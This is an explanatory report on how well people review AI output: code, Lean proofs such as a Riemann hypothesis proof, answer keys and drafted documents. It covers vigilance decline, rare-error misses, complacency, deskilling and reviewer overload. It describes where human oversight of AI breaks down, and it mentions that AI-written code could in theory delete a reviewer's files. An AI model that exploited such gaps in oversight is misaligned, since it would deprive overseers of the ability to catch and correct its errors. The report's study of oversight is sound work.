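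People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. The second comparison is a demanding standard, because an organisation doesn't always know in advance which of the two is better. The results varied widely between experiments and depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

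In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People working alone identified 81% of the birds, and with the AI they reached 90%, better than either alone. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right only about 55% of the time, close to chance. With the AI they reached 69%, still four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine and when to trust themselves.

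Most of those experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, didn't involve generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI on its own. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers caution that other differences between the experiments might explain this. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work by hand. Individual figures may therefore contain mistakes, but the overall pattern is similar to that in the earlier, largely separate set of experiments.

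Theoretical work helps explain why a good reviewer and a good machine don't always do better together than alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models what happens as an AI system becomes more capable. Above one threshold, its advice starts to help the person. Above a second, higher threshold, the person does more harm by misusing the advice than good by adding their own knowledge. The combination beats both the person and the AI only between those thresholds. If the AI's information mostly overlaps with the person's, the thresholds move closer together, and there may be no level of capability at which the combination is best.

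Human review also helps less when the person and the machine make mistakes on the same cases. If a radiologist and a program both miss the faintest cancers, neither can catch the other's mistakes, however accurate they are on other cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how different the two sets of mistakes must be for collaboration to help. Current models didn't meet this requirement on a range of real-world forecasting tests, and prompts designed to make their mistakes less like people's had limited success.

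### When overriding a machine helps

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer examines all 100, corrects two of the five errors, and replaces three right answers with wrong ones. The final answers are right in 95 + 2 − 3 = 94 cases, so the review made the results slightly worse.

This reviewer caught 40% of the errors and overturned only about 3% of the correct answers. But there were 19 times as many correct answers as errors, so the reviewer introduced more errors than they fixed.

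The general condition follows from counting both effects. Let *p* be the prevalence of errors, *H* the reviewer's detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Let *r* be the share of detected errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer, since someone can see that a diagnosis is wrong and then choose another wrong one. If the reviewer's answer is final, then:

change in accuracy = *p* × *H* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

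Review raises accuracy only if this is positive, which means that

*H* × *r* ÷ *F* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

In the example, *r* is 1 because the reviewer got both corrections right. The left side is 0.40 ÷ 0.032, or about 12.7, and the right side is 19. For the review to improve accuracy, the reviewer would have to detect more errors or overturn fewer correct answers. If the reviewer made the same two corrections but overturned one correct answer, accuracy would rise to 96%.

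The table shows how the same reviewer would change the results of better and worse models, assuming the reviewer's rates stay the same.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.5 | 85.5% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 91.2% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 94.0% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 3.1 | 96.3% |

This reviewer helps when the model is less than about 93% accurate and makes results worse when the model is more accurate than that. An organisation that introduced review when its model was poor may therefore need to test whether review still helps after an upgrade. In practice, a reviewer may learn to object less often to a better model, which would limit the harm. But they may also find fewer of its errors, and long reliance on the model may weaken their own skill.

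Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they rarely are. Let *A* be the harm done by accepting a wrong answer from the machine, *B* the harm done by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and *K* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worth having if

*p* × *H* × *r* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *F* × *B* + *K*

In the example, the two corrections outweigh the three wrong reversals if *A* is more than one and a half times *B*, ignoring the reviewer's time. Suppose the corrections are cancers that the model missed, and the reversals are healthy patients called back for another scan. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the review prevents 40 units of harm and causes three, even though it lowers accuracy. If the reviewer instead cancels two needless recalls and dismisses three real cancers, accuracy is again 94%, but the review prevents two units of harm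 and causes 60.

An organisation can reduce *B* by not automatically accepting the reviewer's answer. If an objection leads to another test, or to a discussion with someone who knows the subject better, a false alarm may waste only time. This approach suits tasks in which the reviewer is good at noticing that something may be wrong but no better than the machine at finding the right answer.

The number of overrides doesn't show whether review is helping. The reviewer in the example overrode five answers and lowered accuracy to 94%. Another reviewer who overrode five, correcting four errors and spoiling one right answer, would have raised it to 98%. Someone can distinguish the two by establishing the right answers only in the cases each reviewer overrode, because review can't change the accuracy of answers left alone.

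## Reviewing machine-written code and mathematical proofs

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code. A careful reviewer reads about 200 lines an hour, so one person would need about 85,000 hours to read it once, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

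Nobody read it that way, yet experts declared it correct the next day. Most machine-written code is far shorter, but a programmer with an afternoon to check a few thousand lines can't read all of it properly either, and has to decide what to leave to a computer.

### How many defects code reviewers find

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, in which they review their own designs and then their own code. When they reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower, they found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

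Reading speed made a difference even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for the developers' ability. But the developers chose their own reading speed, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. For example, recording a defect takes time, so finding more defects could itself slow a review. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which draws on courses in the same method, reports a similar share, with design reviews catching 53% of the defects developers introduced while designing.

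The size of a change also seems to affect how well people review it. CM Crossroads describes a software vendor's field study in which the number of defects found per 1,000 lines dropped sharply when reviewers looked at more than 200 lines at once. According to a summary of a code review study on mikeconley.ca, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. These figures don't measure the share of defects that reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Large changes may include more routine code with fewer defects, in which case the drop exaggerates how much worse people review them.

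### When an AI system writes the code

In Kemerer and Paulk's study, developers caught about half of their defects when they reviewed 200 lines an hour. An AI system might write a 2,000-line change in a few minutes, but reviewing it at that pace would take ten hours. A reviewer with only one hour would have to read ten times faster.

According to CM Crossroads, new code typically contains at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines. If the AI system introduced defects at only a tenth of that rate, the change would contain ten, and even the ten-hour review would probably miss four or five of them.

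That estimate assumes people review AI-written code as well as those developers reviewed their own, and they may not. Reviewers of AI-written code have to work out what it does before they can judge it, and tidy code can hide a mistake just as fluent prose can. But unlike developers reviewing their own code, they don't hold the beliefs that led to an error, unless they put those beliefs in the prompt.

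Asking for smaller changes helps, as long as the reviewer also gets more time in total. Ten changes of 200 lines still take ten hours to review. A team can have another AI system criticise the code, but someone then has to judge the criticisms. If there isn't time to review everything, the reviewer has to read the code that handles payments or deletes records before the code that sets a button's colour.

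### What tests and static analysis leave to a person

A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but an AI system writes code that gives it only on orders above $50. Tests with orders of $20 and $80 both pass, and together they may run every line of the program, which programmers call full coverage. But the code still charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50.

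Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years.

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can rule out some faults for every input, such as adding a number to text, and can warn about suspicious patterns, such as a calculation whose result the program never uses. It can't reveal that a $50 order should qualify for free delivery, because that rule is in the shop's terms, not in the code.

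If the AI system misread the terms and also wrote the tests, the tests would treat a delivery charge for the $50 customer as correct, and the code would pass. A person can catch this with a source check, comparing the expected results with the terms. Even a shop manager who can't program could read a list of order values and delivery charges and notice that one line is wrong.

| Question | What a computer can check | What a person has to judge |
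|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what was wanted? | Whether the results match the tests | Whether the tests match the real requirement |
| Do the tests cover enough? | Which lines the tests run | Whether they include the cases that matter, such as exactly $50 |
| Does the code contain common faults? | Whether it matches known faulty patterns | Which warnings need action |
| Can someone change it later? | Length, duplication and formatting | Whether another programmer could understand it and alter it safely |

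*Quality Is Free* recommends reviewing code before testing it to reduce costs. That advice comes from people who wrote and repaired their own programs. When an AI system can run the tests and fix the failures cheaply, it is probably better to test first and save the reviewer's time for the last column. But the reviewer should read the tests before trusting them.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input, which tests can't. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

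To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is always even, someone first defines an even number as twice some whole number. They then take any two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, and show that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is twice a whole number. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, from basic axioms or from something already proved. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, so an accepted proof shows that the result holds for every pair of even numbers.

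The kernel checks the proof against the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to check that the statement is the one they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes the theorem in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

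Lean accepts those two lines as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of them, so anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally adds a condition that the number must also be odd. No number is both even and odd, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

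### How experts certified the Riemann proof

Buzzard's post, published eight days before Alpöge's release, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof.

1. **Is the statement right?** The proof uses a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that specialists had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced a formal statement for the library. Alpöge therefore couldn't word the hypothesis to suit the proof, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out.

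2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file of raw proof data. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which records that all 175,187 modules compiled. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there.

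3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The communities wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and the two matched exactly.

4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. This mattered because Lean itself had recently had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

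One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. People had to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the results of the checks, but not the 17 million lines.

As Cornelißen wrote on 22 November, nobody had yet understood the proof. That doesn't make it less certain, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from a proof checker.

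### When even the statement is long

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because a trusted statement already existed. For the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, Buzzard found a proposed Lean statement that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. At 200 lines an hour, checking that it states the conjecture correctly would take at least 50 hours before anyone attempted a proof.

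Buzzard's second example is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and simple groups are the basic pieces that make up all finite ones. The classification lists all of those pieces. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a 43.1-million-line Lean proof of the classification, which would take one reader more than a century at 200 lines an hour. About 5,600 lines hold the definitions that matter. Reading those would take 28 hours at the same speed, though definitions this technical probably take longer.

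Buzzard reported having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no larger family. Buzzard considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and the proof should have failed. But a definition that was too broad would make the list longer and the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

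Code can also compile and prove something other than what a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code doesn't confirm the claimed proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader may see "checked in Lean" and assume that the check covered the main result.

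Buzzard had no reason to expect these 38 to fail the remaining tests, but people hadn't yet run those tests systematically. Some of the tests need powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a much larger machine. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete the reviewer's files.

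The amount of mathematics that needs this kind of check is growing quickly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a large collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. The kernel has checked the proofs, but according to the project, people still need to verify whether the Lean statements match the papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale translation in principle but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage. This could happen if later proofs built on a wrong definition that nobody had read.

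### Errors that survived human review

Axiom's project also found problems that human reviewers had missed. The original proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that translating the proof into Lean exposed many problems, most of them minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom had to depart from the published argument in more noteworthy ways in 34 places.

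The most substantial of these concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom's team proved it in a different way.

Thirty-four departures in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. This measures what remained after review. It can't be turned into a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors the authors and referees had already removed, though they certainly removed some. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) keep a list of corrections to a later series of books on the same theorem and thank 18 people by name for finding errors.

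The way mathematicians referee papers helps explain why the theorem held up even though some of the arguments failed. Referees generally don't check every line. According to Buzzard, quoted in the mathematics magazine Plus, they try to convince themselves that the methods are strong enough to prove the main result. A referee who works this way has a good chance of rejecting a hopeless proof, but can easily miss a faulty step in a sound strategy.

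Many people can read a proof without anyone checking it. The economist Scott Kominers had taught a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann dozens of times and built on it in research before Axiom's software flagged a gap in the proof in 2026. Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. Colleagues Kominers asked thought the assumption made sense and supposed that Aumann knew it, according to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). Each new reader had some reason to trust the proof because so many others already did.

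Software that looks for such gaps can raise false alarms. The AI behind Google DeepMind's collection marked a key claim as refuted in 1,109 of some 28,000 papers, about 4%, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). The project states that a marked paper isn't necessarily wrong. The AI may have mistranslated the claim and then refuted its own version, so someone has to compare each translated claim with the original.

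### When the answer key is wrong

Source checks and tests depend on the source or expected answer being right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.

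The agent's score looked worse at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Errors come to light this way only when the two answers differ. If a physicist and the agent had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had reason to recheck them.

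*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited questions from widely used tests of AI models, focusing on answers that had been marked wrong. On three tests drawn from public sources, only four of 152 apparent errors were mistakes by the model. In the other 148 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer.

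One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the software compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no marks.

For those three tests, the audit covered only questions that one strong model had failed on every attempt, so it doesn't show that 97% of all failures are false alarms. It does show that when an AI system is more reliable than the answer key, the key is wrong in most of their disagreements. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of 1,000 answers wrong, the key is wrong on 4%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 59 answers, and a reviewer who always sides with the key would replace about 39 correct answers with wrong ones.

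When AI-written code fails a test, the test itself may be wrong, so the reviewer should check the requirement before changing the code or the test. If the code passes a wrong test, no failure reveals the error, so the most important expected results are worth checking even when every test passes.

### When experts disagree about what is good

Some work can't be checked against an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Baig et al. used the scores to form 92 pairs of proposals and label the better one in each. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The AI model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

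Baig and colleagues reached such high agreement by discussing their differences before revising their scores, and they kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Agreement would presumably be lower among people working alone to score an ordinary set of proposals.

If the labels always identify the better proposal, an expert who agrees with them on 77% of pairs picks the better one 77% of the time. If the labels are only as reliable as a single expert, and mistakes are independent, the figure is about 87%, because two people who are each right 87% of the time agree on about 77% of pairs. Both figures assume that one proposal in each pair is better, so a detection rate has no clear meaning where experts disagree because they value different things.

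An organisation that asks an expert to approve AI-written proposals can still have the budget, cited papers and statistics fact-checked. But the expert's view on which proposal deserves the money is one informed opinion, and a different expert might well have chosen another.

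## How rare errors, workload and limited authority weaken review

The physicians in the Pakistani trial worked for little more than an hour, and some of them received faulty advice in half their cases. Someone who reviews AI drafts for a living may check hundreds a week, nearly all of them correct, while answering emails and working to a deadline. A short test with many errors can therefore overstate the share of errors the same person will catch at work.

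### Attention over a long shift

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a pointer on a plain white dial, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The pointer moved the same distance every second, except that it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and people had to report each skip. In a two-hour session, they reported 84% of the skips in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the last (Ahr, 1959, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*).

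Many later experiments found the same kind of decline. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

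These results may not apply well to documents, because a wrong date stays on the page instead of disappearing in a second as a skipped step does. In an experiment that Ahr describes, signals remained until someone noticed them, and people did not get slower on average as the session went on, although their speed varied more. The decline was also slight or absent in some complex tasks where people watched six to 36 sources for several hours, though they still missed signals.

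Psychologists also disagree about why performance drops. People might become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. A reviewer can stop looking even with a contract open on the screen. Frequent short breaks are an easy precaution, but Mackworth's ten-point drop is not a good estimate of how much worse a reviewer gets by mid-morning.

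### When errors are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects, a simplified version of screening bags at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

The effect has replicated well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists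 and airport screeners, than for novices.

Haste explains some of the misses. In one set of experiments, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. But people watching dashcam videos for road hazards, who could also correct themselves, still missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare. Mind wandering may cause more misses than haste does, according to the title of Dewis, Hout and colleagues' *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026).

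A reviewer who catches most common errors may still miss many rare ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game that imitates airport screening spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who corrects formatting in every other AI draft may see an invented quotation only once a year, and may be more likely to miss it for that reason.

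But laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect for reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, which reviewers seldom do. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people did the opposite. As clear cases became rarer, they began to count milder ones. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a false statement might similarly begin objecting to harmless wording. The number of objections would then hold steady while serious errors still got through.

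In a master's thesis at the University of New Mexico, Ahr tested how the number of typos in a text affects the share that readers find. Ahr gave 216 students 15 pages from a book about Canada. Over the first ten pages, students with six typos in every five pages found 71% of them, students with 30 found 86%, and students with 120 found 79%.

These results look like a prevalence effect, except that detection dipped at the highest error rate, but the figures were unstable. Students with 15 typos in every five pages found 87% of them in the first five pages and 70% in the next five. Ahr then changed the number of typos for the last five pages. Students given six found about 75%, those given 30 found 74% and those given 120 found 80%, and these differences could be due to chance. If seeing few typos had made students more reluctant to object, they should also have raised fewer false alarms, but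 they did not do so consistently.

The prevalence effect is well established for pictures, but the evidence for it in text is only suggestive. Even Ahr's cleanest version had more than one typo a page, while a good AI system might make one serious error in a hundred pages. It would be unwise to assume that readers are unaffected at that rate.

### How a better machine can make review worse

Suppose the AI system in the 1,000-document example improves until only five documents are wrong instead of 50. A reviewer who still catches 70% of the errors and still wrongly flags 10% of the sound documents will flag about 103. On average, 3.5 of these are wrong and 99.5 are sound. The share of flags that are correct has fallen from about one in four to about one in 29.

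Each time a reviewer objects by mistake, colleagues have to take time to explain that the document is fine, and the reviewer learns to let doubtful passages go. Suppose the reviewer cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% by objecting less readily. If the reviewer is still equally good at telling right documents from wrong ones, the detection rate falls from 70% to 30%. The reviewer now flags about 11 documents and accepts, on average, 3.5 of the five wrong ones.

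Fewer of the accepted documents are still wrong than before the upgrade, when 15 were. But although the machine makes only a tenth as many errors as it used to, the number that get past the reviewer has fallen only to nearly a quarter of what it was.

This reluctance can be reasonable. Under the rule that Peh and colleagues set out, a reviewer who gives equal weight to wrong and sound documents should now object only when the evidence favours an error by 199 to 1, up from 19 to 1. If a wrong document matters ten times as much as a sound one, the threshold is about 20 to 1, and a reviewer who follows it would catch only about 23% of the errors. If it matters a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 2 to 1, and the reviewer should keep objecting as before, even though 97% of the objections are mistaken.

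An organisation that wants the errors caught therefore has to accept many false alarms and tell its reviewers that it does. Reviewers who hear only complaints about wasted time will reasonably conclude that the errors don't matter much.

People may also spend less time checking a machine that they know is good. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to keep the total time spent as low as possible, including the time somebody later spends dealing with missed errors. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

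*s*(*V*) = 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of checking find the most, and each further minute finds less. Let *R* be the minutes it takes to fix an error found during the check, *c* the minutes that a missed one costs later, and *q* the share of drafts that are wrong. The best checking time is then

*V* = κ ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where *q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

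If *q* is below *q*†, checking takes more time than it saves and the worker should not check at all. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, which puts *q*† at about 0.85%. The table applies those values to four AI systems.

| Drafts that are wrong | Checking time per draft | Detection rate | Wrong drafts left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
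| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

As the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker saves more than 11 minutes a draft, but the finished work gets no more accurate.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and real reviewers don't solve this equation. They also rarely know *q*, and if they guess too low, they miss more errors. A worker who believes that 1% of the drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10% checks each for less than a minute and leaves about 85 wrong drafts per 1,000 instead of 8.5. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

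### Watching a machine that seldom changes

People can also stop checking because a machine behaves the same way for a long time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four half-hour sessions in a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel while a computer monitored for malfunctions and corrected them, and they had to catch any it missed.

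In one experiment, some participants worked with a computer that caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the computer missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on this work, describes a group of 24 people. Every ten minutes there were 16 malfunctions, and the computer caught either 14 or nine of them. People whose computer alternated between these two rates soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose computer kept to one rate stayed far below that. Whether a computer with a constant rate missed two malfunctions or seven made no significant difference.

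This result therefore doesn't depend on failures being rare, so the prevalence effect can't explain it. People seem to have decided early how closely to watch the computer and then kept to that decision. When the computer stopped working altogether, those who had grown used to constant performance did better than before but didn't catch up with the others.

In the 1993 experiments, the effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the computer was. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 literature review likewise links complacency to competing tasks. The comparison with document review is loose, because a document, unlike a gauge, doesn't change while the reviewer is doing something else. But many reviewers do have other work, and an organisation can fix that by setting aside hours in which review is their only job.

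### Losing the skill to check

Automation can make the remaining human work harder, as Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal running, but the operator's skill fades without daily practice.

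The operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing at that moment. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog summary of the paper, explains that people learn how a process works by using it and seeing the results, and that even a skilled person needs time to take in its current state. Someone who must take over in ten seconds has neither the practice nor the time.

Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, it can't expect those people to recognise which of the computer's decisions are wrong. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

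The same could happen with documents. A lawyer learns to recognise a doubtful argument partly by reading cases and writing briefs. If software does both for several years, the lawyer may become less able to judge the briefs they sign, and junior lawyers might never learn how.

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four centres in Poland began using AI that points out growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Looking only at examinations done without AI, Budzyń and colleagues compared the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after that change.

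That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop had a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*.

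But this was an observational study, and something else may have changed over the same months. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. After the AI arrived, the centres decided at random which examinations would use it, which stopped doctors from keeping the difficult ones for the AI but didn't make the earlier and later patients comparable. The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change of habit, such as searching less carefully after getting used to the AI pointing things out.

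Even if AI caused the whole drop, the result comes from a few months at four centres and concerns doctors working without AI. It doesn't show that they found fewer adenomas when they used it. Still, reviewers have to rely on their own skill in the cases that AI misses. Having people regularly do some of the work from scratch would keep them in practice and show whether their skill is declining.

### Approving hundreds of items a day

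A reviewer can be rested, skilled and suspicious and still have too much to read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for proper review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is now the number of items, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewing time available. Someone with six hours a day and 180 documents has two minutes for each. If a source check takes ten minutes, they can check 36 of the documents properly and skip the other 144, or rush all 180.

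Naito cites evidence from patent offices that time pressure weakens review. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem, because AI can increase the number of documents quickly. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity would absorb the growth for about 2.6 years. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

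Doctors also review in bulk when software drafts their replies to patients' messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in an experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in such drafts. Because the figure comes from an experiment, it can't show how much lack of time contributed to the missed errors.

Programmers face a similar stream of requests from AI agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. Many agents ask permission before each risky step. Anthropic said in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

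The 93% approval rate doesn't show that the users were negligent, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 93% of the requests if that share were harmless. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 documents with five errors to compare reviewers by the share they approve.

| Reviewer | Documents approved | Wrong documents approved |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.5% | 0 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 89.7% | 1.5 |
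| Catches 30%, wrongly flags 1% | 98.9% | 3.5 |
| Flags five documents at random | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 5 |

A reviewer who flags only the five faulty documents has the same approval rate as one who flags five at random. Setting a target for rejections would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound documents.

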